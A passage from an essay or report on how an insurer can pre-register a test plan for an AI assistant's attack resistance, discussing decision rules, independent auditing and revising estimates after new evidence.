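Before the test, the insurer could write a short plan setting out which version, language and tools to test, what counts as a success, how many attempts to make, which wider class to use if there are too few results, and what rate would lead it to buy the safeguard. Current guidance supports much of this. The first of Zhao and colleagues' five steps is to declare the change and the decision rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe comparing risks with criteria set in advance as a standard part of risk management,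 and Bengio and colleagues report that many developers now have "if-then commitments", which tie specific safeguards to thresholds set beforehand.

A plan doesn't help if its author already knows where the system is strong. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and may have been able to block the publication of bad results. The insurer should therefore write the plan itself or have someone independent write it, and get the right to see every result.

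Fixing the class in advance can also conflict with the principle of total evidence, that an estimate should use all the relevant evidence available. If an engineer discovers after the test that most of the successful attacks used a connection the insurer's assistant doesn't have, it would be wrong to ignore that. But the insurer can report the planned figure first, then the revised one and the reason for the change, so that others can judge whether the insurer would also have revised the figure if the discovery had raised it.
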